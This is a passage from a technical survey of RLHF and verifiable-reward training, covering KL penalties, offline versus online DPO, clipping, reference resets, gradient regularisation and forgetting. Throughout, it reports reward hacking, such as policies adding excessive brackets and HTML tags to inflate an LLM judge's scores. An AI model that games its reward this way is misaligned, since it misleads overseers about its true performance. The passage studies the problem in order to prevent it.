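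A range of two orders of magnitude is reassuring, but a threshold of 10⁻⁴ is higher than it sounds. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the average probability is only about 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the tokens below the threshold together have 1% of the probability at each position, a 300-token response sampled from π_b has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. The test would then label most responses from π_b as unsupported, even though it is meant to recognise them.

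Mao and colleagues warned that thresholding an estimated density requires an extremely precise estimator, and that densities are especially hard to estimate for unfamiliar actions. Their own method queries the behaviour model only at recorded actions, whereas BSPO queries it on text the policy has just written, where the estimate may itself be an extrapolation.

Rare tokens can also be correct, since a surname, a chemical formula or the answer to a calculation may be hard to predict. If a correct token's probability is below the threshold, BSPO gives it the same minimum value as nonsense. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) argues that unlikely tokens help a model keep exploring when it trains on problems with checkable answers. A checking program can score such tokens correctly, whereas a learned reward model may not, so there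 is more reason to exclude rare tokens in RLHF.

In offline reinforcement learning, *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to separate beneficial unfamiliar actions from harmful ones instead of penalising both. It shows that the actions it classes as beneficial have higher Q-values. But those values come from the learned critic, which may be unreliable on unfamiliar actions.

### Common tokens in unfamiliar responses

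The plain-worded policy from the earlier example passes BSPO's test at every token, yet the behaviour policy would write that exact reply with a probability of only about 10⁻³⁵. A reward model may judge the reply accurately if plain wording has a similar effect everywhere, but inaccurately if 50 plain words in a row produce a style it has never scored. The token probabilities are the same in both cases. Language models also tend to assign high probability to repetition, so a reply that has begun to loop can look well supported at each token.

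*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses a stricter definition that requires the state and action together to be common in the data. For text, the state is the whole prefix, and almost no long prefix would be common enough to qualify. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives a formal example of the same gap in a different setting, where a model trains on responses from an older version of itself. The two versions' token probabilities can look compatible even when the chi-squared divergence between their prefix distributions is arbitrarily large.

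One way to keep prefixes familiar is to start from recorded ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, groups BSPO with DR-PO, which resets online training to informative states from the preference dataset. The text the policy then adds can still become unfamiliar. Unfamiliar prompts are a harder problem because, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, the reward model may be unable to judge any response to them.

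*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) defines support by whole responses, but in terms of what the policy can still produce. Its *effective rewardable support* is the set of successful responses that appear within a fixed number of samples. Training on mathematics could make successful responses to a later instruction-following task too rare to learn from, and constraints towards the reference model only partly prevented this. BSPO limits what the policy may produce, but does nothing to keep such responses from becoming rare.

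### Familiarity in the reward model's features

Other methods detect unfamiliar responses using the reward model's internal features, which summarise the whole response. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that compares the last-layer features of a new prompt and response with those of the preference data. The preference data are the right comparison, but last-layer features may not capture what makes a response unfamiliar. Miao and colleagues' feature penalty instead compares responses with those of the SFT model.

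Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden features on ordinary responses. The prediction tends to be worse on unusual responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward. They tested it with best-of-n sampling from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy at the best number of samples, then at 512 samples.

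| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Lowest penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three sets of problems. On GSM8K at 512 samples, a well-tuned penalty gave 81.0% when the network predicted the reward model's features, but 74.9% at the same weight when it predicted the output of a random network.

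On the two less familiar sets, though, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked best. Typical responses may be more likely to be correct on these problems, in which case the results are weak evidence about tasks where the best answer is unusual. The predictor was also trained on the language model's own responses in place of the reward model's training data. Choosing among 512 samples shifts the policy at most 5.2 nats from the original, so the tests do not cover the larger shifts that reinforcement learning can produce.

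Retraining the reward model can also move the region in which it is reliable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's responses. Without new labels, this reached a higher final reward than standard PPO, but reweighting can only emphasise existing comparisons.

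## Does cautious offline training help when the model later trains on its own samples?

Offline training is often only a first stage. It takes little compute, and online training afterwards can correct some of its mistakes. In robotics, researchers found that cautious value estimates from the first stage could ruin a good policy as soon as online training began. Caution also has an apparent benefit, since a policy that has stayed near its data should start the second stage where the reward model is most reliable.

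### Values too low to protect a good policy

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai et al., 2023) tracked a CQL policy on a simulated pick-and-place task. When online training started, the success rate dropped and the average Q-value jumped. The success rate recovered while the Q-values rose to their true scale, so the policy used much of its new experience to regain its earlier performance.

Suppose the policy's usual action in some state earns 10, but CQL has lowered its estimated value to 2. While exploring, the policy tries another action, which earns 4. The estimate for that action rises to about 4, which is now the highest in the state, so the policy switches to the worse action. It switches back only after further experience has corrected the estimate for the usual action.

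Cal-QL prevents this by putting a floor under the values. Nakamoto and colleagues call a value function *calibrated* if the policy's average Q-value in each recorded state is at least the V-value of some weaker policy. In practice they use the behaviour policy, whose value V_b(s) they estimate from the rewards that followed state s in the recorded episode. This estimate needs no backups, so it avoids extrapolation error. The conservative penalty becomes

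α · [ E max( Q(s, a), V_b(s) ) − Q(s, a_data) ], with a drawn from π.

Once Q(s, a) falls below V_b(s), the maximum no longer depends on Q(s, a), so the penalty stops lowering it. If the behaviour policy's return is 6 in the example, the usual action keeps a value of about 6 or more, and an action with a return of 4 cannot replace it.

The table gives averages over 11 simulated robot tasks, with scores out of 100. The last column is the average shortfall during online training, where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

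| Method | Score before online training | Score after | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, with no conservative penalty online | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

The third row shows that dropping the penalty at the start of online training does not fix the problem, because the values are already too low by then. Cal-QL's benefit also depended on the data. In a maze where every recording followed the same route, CQL's performance fell and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not fall. With varied recordings of the same maze, the two methods performed alike because CQL's values were already above the floor.

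This failure can occur only when value estimates carry over from one training stage to the next. It could affect ILQL or Q-SFT if online training continued from their stored values. Preference training usually passes on only the policy, and DPO's implicit rewards have no absolute level that could be too low. In most language-model training, then, offline caution can affect the online stage only through the initial policy and the responses it samples.

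### Do fresh samples help at all?

Three studies from 2024 examined why online and offline training often perform differently, even though DPO and the reward model in standard RLHF learn from the same preference pairs.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss for online and offline training and changed only the source of the responses. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that trains the difference between two log-ratios towards a fixed target. An 11-billion-parameter model labelled four public datasets in place of human judges. The offline policies trained on these labels, while the online policies trained on fresh responses labelled by a preference model, which had itself been trained on those same labels. The policies and the preference model had 770 million parameters each.

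Online and offline training both eventually overoptimised, but at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more comparisons. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets. Poor tuning of the offline runs is an unlikely explanation, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for those runs and only one for the online runs.

They also tested whether online training does better simply because it covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Except on one dataset of chatbot conversations, this did little better than ordinary offline training, even though the responses and labels were the same as in the online run. Light shuffling did no harm. The pairs therefore seem to help most when they resemble what the policy would write at that point in training.

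Tang and colleagues also trained the SFT model offline on pairs generated by the final online policy, which was much stronger, but the SFT model barely improved. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, so data close to the starting policy were more useful than higher-quality data far from it. This modestly supports caution in the offline stage, because a policy that stays near the source of its pairs can keep learning from them.

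The offline policies did learn what the loss trained them to do. Used as classifiers, they picked the preferred response in 60–70% of recorded pairs. The online policies were right less than half the time but still wrote better responses. Increasing policy size, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap in response quality only slowly.

### A penalty that sees the model's own responses

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) offer a theoretical explanation in *The Importance of Online Data*. DPO's implicit penalty acts only on recorded responses, whereas the KL penalty in online RLHF acts on whatever the policy generates. Suppose the reference model generates each of two equally good responses half the time and never generates a third, worthless one. A policy that gives them probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% has the same log-ratio for both good responses, so it has the same DPO loss as the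 reference model, but its KL divergence from that model is infinite. An online learner would sample the third response about once in 50 attempts and incur the penalty.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO requires all-policy coverage. Online RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a KL divergence of 2R′/β from the reference model, provided the learned reward lies between −R′ and R′. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, which still allows some responses to become vastly more likely than under the reference model. Song and colleagues suspect that a KL penalty without explicit pessimism cannot achieve χPO's single-policy guarantee.

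HyPO trains on fixed preference pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh responses from the model, which don't need labels. Its effects on Reddit summarization, averaged over three seeds, are below.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL, DPO | KL, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

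HyPO's fresh responses had no scores, so its gain cannot come from a better reward signal. Part of the benefit of online training therefore seems to come from penalising drift where it happens. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO in published results on the same task. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, HyPO had a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO.

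### When the best responses are rare

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when fresh samples matter. They varied how many responses the policy generated before each round of updates, from 64 to 256. With larger batches, more of the updates used responses from an outdated policy.

In one task, shorter responses earned higher rewards, so the best ones were very unlikely under the reference model. Fresher samples led to faster progress and better results there. In another task, responses of average length earned the highest rewards, and freshness made almost no difference. Skewing the first task's preference data by cutting about 95% of the responses short widened the advantage of fresh samples. Fresher samples also helped a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions.

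Outdated responses were not always harmful. PPO could make eight updates on each response without losing performance, probably because it limits the influence of responses that the current policy has become much more or less likely to write. An online version of DPO did best on both tasks that rewarded short responses, ahead of offline DPO and PPO.

Tajwar and colleagues did not vary how cautious an earlier offline stage was, but their results suggest when that caution would matter. A large β does little harm if the reference model already writes good responses often. If it rarely does, online training must change the model more, which gives it more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model.

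### Semi-online training and the 2025–2026 evidence

Later work treated offline and online training as two ends of a scale. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated responses with a copy of the policy that they refreshed every s training steps. Refreshing at every step is online training, never refreshing is offline, and anything in between is semi-online. They trained separate models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for general instructions, where a reward model scored the responses. In the table, an older GPT-4 judged the responses for AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o judged those for Arena-Hard, another test of general instructions.

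| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

On mathematics, even s = 100 was enough to reach 58.9%. Samples therefore need to be recent but not perfectly fresh, which agrees with the light-shuffling result from Tang and colleagues. The offline runs used responses from the starting model and the same source of scores as the online runs, so better labels do not explain the gap. Reward-model errors cannot explain it on mathematics either, because those runs used no reward model. The large gains on general instructions need more careful interpretation because the reward model gave higher scores to long responses and the policies learned to write them. However, AlpacaEval 2 corrects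 for length, and Lanchantin and colleagues chose their final models by a length-corrected score.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) also found a gap between online and offline DPO with identical settings and equal numbers of updates. In the same paper, a round of online DPO improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human data. An offline first stage can therefore be a useful start, but this comparison does not show how cautious that stage should be.

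Part of the gap may come from having a separate preference model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared such a model with DPO's implicit one, using the same pairs and the same starting network. The separate model estimated preference probabilities more accurately and was better at judging newly generated responses. They then trained a policy offline on its probabilities instead of the recorded yes-or-no choices. This policy did about as well as one trained with three rounds of DPO on fresh samples and took about 42% less time to train. Better labels are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the shuffled pairs of Tang and colleagues also had labels from a separate preference model, and training on them still did worse than online training.

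Online training can also do worse than offline training. In *CroCo* (2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter model for European languages, offline DPO raised the average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 and kept it there. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting score and fluctuated more. *CroCo* suggests that the online policy exploited biases in an external reward model, whereas offline training used that model only once, to label a fixed dataset. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only one model and one language.

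Cost is another reason to stay offline, especially for agents whose attempts take many steps. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents with offline DPO to avoid the expense of online interaction. Its roughly 21,000 preference pairs come from the fine-tuned model's own attempts, so they are close to what the policy would produce, at least at the start of DPO training.

### Pessimism's Paradox

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether online training is safer after a more cautious offline stage, and concluded that it is less safe. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each resulting policy online on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the proxy reward and accuracy on the problems as the true reward.

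To measure damage, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy at each step by their starting values, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. A positive gap means the proxy has grown faster than accuracy. They added up only the positive gaps over the run.

| β | Cumulative damage | Disagreement among reward models | Distance from the reward models' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 | about 0.175 |
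| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 | not given |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 | about 0.163 |

The damage rises with β, but three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so ranking them cannot produce the reported significance level of below 0.05. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars, and they acknowledge the need to test more settings and models. All three settings are also cautious by ordinary standards, since β = 0.05 or 0.1 is common for DPO.

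A more serious problem is that raising β affected the online stage as well as the offline one, because it also increased the weight of the online loss's penalty for leaving the DPO checkpoint. A heavier penalty can slow improvements in accuracy as well as exploitation of the reward models, so the experiment does not show that the offline stage caused the difference. Departures were also measured from each run's own checkpoint, not from a shared reference model.

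The damage measure is unreliable too. Most gaps were negative, meaning that accuracy had grown faster than the proxy, the reverse of reward hacking. Sahoo and colleagues take the negative gaps to mean that the proxy overestimates true performance, but their own formula implies the opposite. Because the measure discards negative gaps, a run whose gap fluctuates around zero still accumulates damage whenever the gap is positive.

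Dividing by starting values makes the runs hard to compare. If accuracy stays constant and the proxy rises by 0.5, the gap is 0.5 for a run whose proxy started at 1 but 5 for a run whose proxy started at 0.1. In the β = 0.31 run, the gap reached about −3 million. The most likely cause is a starting accuracy of zero. The formula adds only about 0.0000001 to the denominator, so a later accuracy of 36% would then produce a gap of that size. If so, the large negative gaps in the least cautious run reflect a rise in accuracy from a very low start, and its damage score is weak evidence about hacking.

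The measurements provide little support for the proposed mechanism. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a large β makes the policy less varied, which pushes its responses away from the reward models' training data and into regions where those models disagree. But entropy was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three checkpoints, and the most cautious policy gained a little entropy during online training. Its responses were closer to the reward models' data, as the conventional view predicts. Disagreement rose with β, but mostly between the two lower settings, while almost all of the extra damage appeared between the two higher ones.

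The theory is also inconsistent. The main text states that entropy never increases with β, but the appendix proof concludes that it never decreases. The proof also omits the reference model's probabilities, so it holds only if the reference model is uniform. In general, entropy can rise or fall as β grows. Suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rarer one has a reward 1 point higher. The optimal policy almost always chooses the rarer response when β is tiny, splits evenly at β = 0.46, and returns towards 90% and 10% as β grows further.

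The experiment is a reasonable warning that a cautious offline stage does not guarantee a safe online stage. The reported increase in disagreement among the reward models is worth following up, but it does not establish that caution causes reward hacking. The experiment also tested only a stronger version of DPO's usual constraint, and methods that are pessimistic about poorly supported responses, such as χPO, might behave differently.

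A decisive experiment would vary the offline β and the online penalty separately, with several seeds for each combination. The offline β values should include the usual 0.05 and 0.1, and one group of runs should skip the offline stage. All runs would use the same reward models and reference model online, and would report accuracy and proxy reward without dividing them by their starting values. The results would support the claim if, under the same online penalty, policies with a more cautious offline stage reached lower accuracy at the same proxy reward and fell further from their peak accuracy. If the difference disappeared once the online penalty was equal, the offline stage would not be the cause.

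## When can the constraint to the original model be dropped?

So far the reward has mostly been a learned estimate, but for some tasks a program can check the result. It can compare the final number in a solution with the known answer, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These checks do not extrapolate from familiar responses, so they treat a response that the reference model would write once in a billion attempts exactly like a typical one. The policy therefore no longer has to stay among familiar responses.

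That removes one reason for the KL penalty but leaves several others. A model may learn to pass a check without doing the task. Training may also erase abilities that the reward does not measure, make responses nearly identical, or become unstable.

An experiment by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how much depends on the quality of the check. They trained Qwen2.5 models on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K with two sources of reward for correctness. One was a rule that compared answers. The other was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the true answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

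| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Without KL penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| With KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model did far worse without the penalty. Models trained without it learned to add excessive brackets and new HTML tags, which led the judge to score them too highly. The models are small, and only the 0.5B results are averaged over several seeds, but a gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to be noise.

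### Can the penalty block new abilities?

The best-known recipe without a KL penalty is *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training reasoning models. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model can move far from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning.

The KL objective gives some idea of when the constraint would matter. If a correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of being correct by e^(1/β). *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common β for this kind of training, which gives a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁰. With that β, the optimal policy would solve a problem almost every time even if the reference model solves it only once in a million attempts. With β = 0.1, it would solve the same problem only about 2% of the time.

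The penalty is more restrictive when a model is being trained to reason at length. A policy cannot gain by moving more than 1/β nats from the original model, because the penalty would then exceed the largest possible reward of 1. At β = 0.04 the limit is 25 nats for the whole response, or an average of 0.0025 nats per token for a solution of 10,000 tokens. A model that switches from short answers to long, self-correcting ones could easily need more. The penalty therefore hinders learning a new style of writing more than it hinders producing rare correct answers in the old style.

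*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the reference model makes mistakes, a KL penalty on the full distribution of responses always keeps the optimal policy from reaching perfect accuracy. The proof is sound, but at the usual β the shortfall can be negligible. A more practical obstacle is that successes may be too rare to sample. If one occurs once in a million attempts, a group of 16 responses will almost never contain one, with or without the penalty.

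The KL penalty is often removed, but there is little direct evidence that it limits how much models improve. *DAPO* raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%. Its breakdown attributes that gain to other changes, such as skipping problems where the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, and has no entry for removing the KL term. The 0.5B result in the table above is a cleaner comparison, though on a much smaller model.

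### What current recipes do

Many published recipes now omit the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls this common practice and reports that dropping the penalty caused neither overoptimisation nor instability. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also omits it and notes that recent large open systems have converged on the same choice.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) is an important exception because it keeps the term in its objective and adjusts the strength by domain. According to the report, a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. Reasoning and agent tasks used rule-based rewards, while a language model graded general tasks against written criteria. Varying the strength by domain makes sense for such a mixture, although the report gives no figures for the different strengths.

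*DeepSeek-V3.2* also corrects how the penalty is computed. Many implementations estimate it from a sampled token with the formula ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref/π. When tokens are sampled from the current policy, this estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is not. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 0.01%, ρ is 1,000, and the gradient raises the token's probability with a weight of 999 instead of the correct log 1,000, or about 6.9. *DeepSeek-V3.2* fixes this by multiplying the estimate by the token's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it.

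*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that this popular estimator gives biased gradients whether it is used in the reward or the loss. Some experiments whose poor results were attributed to the KL penalty may therefore have tested a faulty version of it.

The successor, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), uses KL divergence to merge specialist models into one. It first trains each specialist separately with reinforcement learning. The merged model then writes its own responses, and training reduces its KL divergence from more than ten specialists, weighted by importance. This replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on all the domains together. The merged model therefore stays close to the better-trained specialists instead of to its own starting point.

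### Clipping limits each update, not the total

A recipe without a KL penalty usually still limits how the policy changes. PPO and GRPO compare the current policy with the recent version that generated the responses. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a factor of 1 + ε, *clipping* removes the incentive to raise it further, and a similar rule applies to reductions below 1 − ε. The comparison resets with each new batch of responses.

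Suppose a token starts with a probability of 1% and training keeps favouring it. With ε = 0.2, its probability can reach about 1.2% after one batch and 1.44% after two. After 22 batches it can pass 50% without breaking the per-batch limit. A KL penalty would still compare it with the original 1%. Clipping limits how fast the model changes, which helps with stability, but it doesn't limit the total change over thousands of steps.

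Gao and colleagues noted that this limit on speed appeared to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, but they could not explain why.

*DAPO* raises the upper limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one from 1.2 to 1.28, and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. The standard upper limit barely restrains a token that already has a probability of 90%, but it lets a token at 1% gain only 0.2 percentage points per batch. Raising the limit kept the responses more varied and, when added to the earlier changes, raised the AIME score from 36% to 38%.

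Other safeguards deal with outdated samples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* ignores a below-average response if the policy has moved too far from the version that generated it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* limits tokens to at most two training steps old, and also discusses mismatches between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it. These measures provide some of the stability that a KL penalty might, without tying the model to its original behaviour.

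### Flaws in the checks themselves

Rule-based checks also make mistakes, and *DAPO* addressed two that a KL penalty would not have corrected. A program that compares answers can reject a correct one because of its format, so *DAPO* rewrote its training problems to have whole-number answers. A sound solution could also lose reward because it was too long and had been cut off. Ignoring these cut-off responses raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%.

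Checks can also reward the wrong thing. Ackermann and colleagues used a rule that gave separate credit for correctness and formatting, and without regularisation the 0.5B model optimised mainly for formatting. In another test, they trained a 1.5B model on the competition problems of MATH, and between steps 250 and 1,000 its accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest group but rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest. The rule marked every answer correctly here, but an average over all problems can hide a decline on the hard ones.

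Results differ between earlier and later recipes on how common overoptimisation is. In *Tulu 3* (2024), weakening the KL penalty moved the model further from its starting point and usually lowered its average score, even with verifiable rewards. The exception was one setting where the highest score came at the largest distance. *Olmo 3* reports no such harm from removing the penalty altogether. The recipes differ in too many ways to isolate the reason.

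*ARMOR* (2026) examines a late-training failure in which the training reward keeps rising but accuracy on held-out problems collapses. Its training starts from a checkpoint already trained with DAPO. If the same kind of rule grades both sets of problems, a flaw in the rule would tend to raise both scores, so this pattern looks more like overfitting to the training problems or a loss of variety than the effect of such a flaw. According to *ARMOR*, a policy can still collapse onto a narrow set of high-reward patterns under the usual KL penalty.

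### Resetting the reference model

One compromise is to keep the penalty but update the reference model. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues say these resets were originally meant to stop the KL term from dominating the reward. ProRL resets when the reward stagnates, while Ackermann and colleagues reset after a fixed number of steps.

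In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. If every stage reaches the optimum, each one multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling, so after i stages the factor is exp(i·r/β). A single stage with a penalty of β/i would give the same policy. For example, five stages with β = 0.1 are equivalent to one with β = 0.02.

Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with fixed penalties on a summarisation task judged by a gold reward model. Resets clearly beat every fixed penalty they tried for three of the four models. Pythia-1B won 78.1% of comparisons with reference summaries when trained with resets and 62.2% with a fixed penalty. For the fourth model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, resets scored half a percentage point lower than a fixed penalty.

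The path training takes must therefore matter, as well as its theoretical endpoint. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient of the average reward may help explain why. The gradient grew sharply after each reset and shrank again after the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses.

### Gradient regularisation in place of the KL penalty

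This observation led them to penalise the gradient directly. Their reasoning is that hacked rewards are often sharp peaks, where a small change in a response makes a large difference to its score although its true quality hardly changes. If J is the policy's average proxy reward, the method maximises

J − c · ‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and c sets the strength. Each update takes three steps.

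1. Generate responses, score them and compute the gradient of J.
2. Move the parameters a small distance along that gradient and compute the gradient again, using the same responses.
3. Divide the difference between the two gradients by the distance moved, and subtract a multiple of the result from the ordinary update.

The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, so the penalty takes effect only on the slopes around it. If one peak is a hundred times more sharply curved than another, and there is only one adjustable parameter, their slopes at a distance of 0.1 from the top might be 10 and 0.1, and the squared slopes 100 and 0.01. Training moves in noisy steps and rarely sits exactly at the top, so the penalty makes the sharp peak much less attractive.

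The extra gradient adds little time to each step. In the MATH runs, it lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating responses took 7.4 seconds.

The researchers compared the methods with a learned reward model on AlpacaFarm, using a grid search to find the best strength of each regulariser at each model size. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preference labels and judged the final responses against reference answers. The win rates were as follows.

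| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation performed best at every model size, by a modest margin for the two smaller models and a larger one for the 3B model. The 1.5B result combines three complete runs with different SFT and reward models. In the run with the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better. Gradient regularisation's advantage was largest when the reward model was weak, which fits the idea that it protects against reward hacking.

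It also gave the best results in the GSM8K experiment at the start of this section. The two models reached 56.2% and 75.7% with the rule, and 41.0% and 67.8% with the judge. So here a model could do without a KL penalty even when the reward was easy to game, but only because something else took the penalty's place, much as PET's pessimistic reward did for short texts.

The theory supports the method less firmly than these results do. It assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution and a true reward that changes smoothly between similar responses, but text is discrete, and changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. A reward model may also overrate a broad class of responses, such as long ones. This would create a flat peak in the modelled reward, and the method could steer training towards it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not see it happen. Nobody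 has yet reported using the method on a model as large as those the laboratories train.

### Does online training forget less anyway?

Even a perfect check does not measure abilities outside the task. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a KL term the objective never refers to the original model, which allows *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. Experiments suggest that online training often avoids this even without a KL term.

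Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with only a reward for success and no KL penalty. Across dozens of runs with different settings, GRPO raised scores on the new task while scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only when it also lost old abilities, most severely in mathematics.

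To find out why, they trained a small network to recognise clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies were perfect. The KL divergence between the original and final networks, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much the network forgot about clothing with an R² of 0.96. Changes in the network's weights predicted it with an R² of at most 0.58. For the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71.

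The choice of algorithm affected forgetting only through this distance. When the researchers used SFT to train the network on the perfect labelling closest to the original network, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. In another test, on the science questions, methods that trained on the model's own samples kept it close to the original, whether or not they also used wrong answers, while methods that trained on outside data moved it further away.

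The paper's proposed explanation is that online reinforcement learning tends to reach the solution nearest to the original model, because it can only reweight responses that the model already produces. Suppose the original model gives one correct solution with a probability of 6% and another with 2%, and is otherwise wrong. Keeping only the correct responses gives a policy that produces them 75% and 25% of the time, with a KL divergence of 2.5 nats from the original model. Imitating an outside expert whose solution had a probability of 0.01% under the original model would give a divergence of 9.2 nats.

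Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion about online data but tested the KL penalty directly. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters using GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The balance between learning and forgetting was about the same, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an arithmetic puzzle, GRPO gained 60.4 points with no measurable forgetting, while SFT gained 25.5 points and lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks.

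Chen and colleagues also found that the link between KL and forgetting does not always hold. One of their results is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the nearest-solution account. They trained models on the original model's own correct responses, which should lead to exactly the 75% and 25% mixture in the example above, yet the models forgot a great deal. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample overfits those responses and misses the intended mixture. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented the forgetting.

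Fresh samples therefore seem to matter more for limiting forgetting than an explicit penalty of the usual strength. But these runs were short. Chen and colleagues trained for two passes through each dataset, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the behaviour of much larger models remains unknown.

### Keeping more than one correct answer

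A small KL divergence does not guarantee variety. In the example with two correct solutions, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps their original ratio of 3 to 1. Without the penalty, every mixture of the two earns the same reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients converge to the perfect policy nearest the original model, which would also keep the ratio, but their proof treats training as a series of complete projections onto the correct responses.

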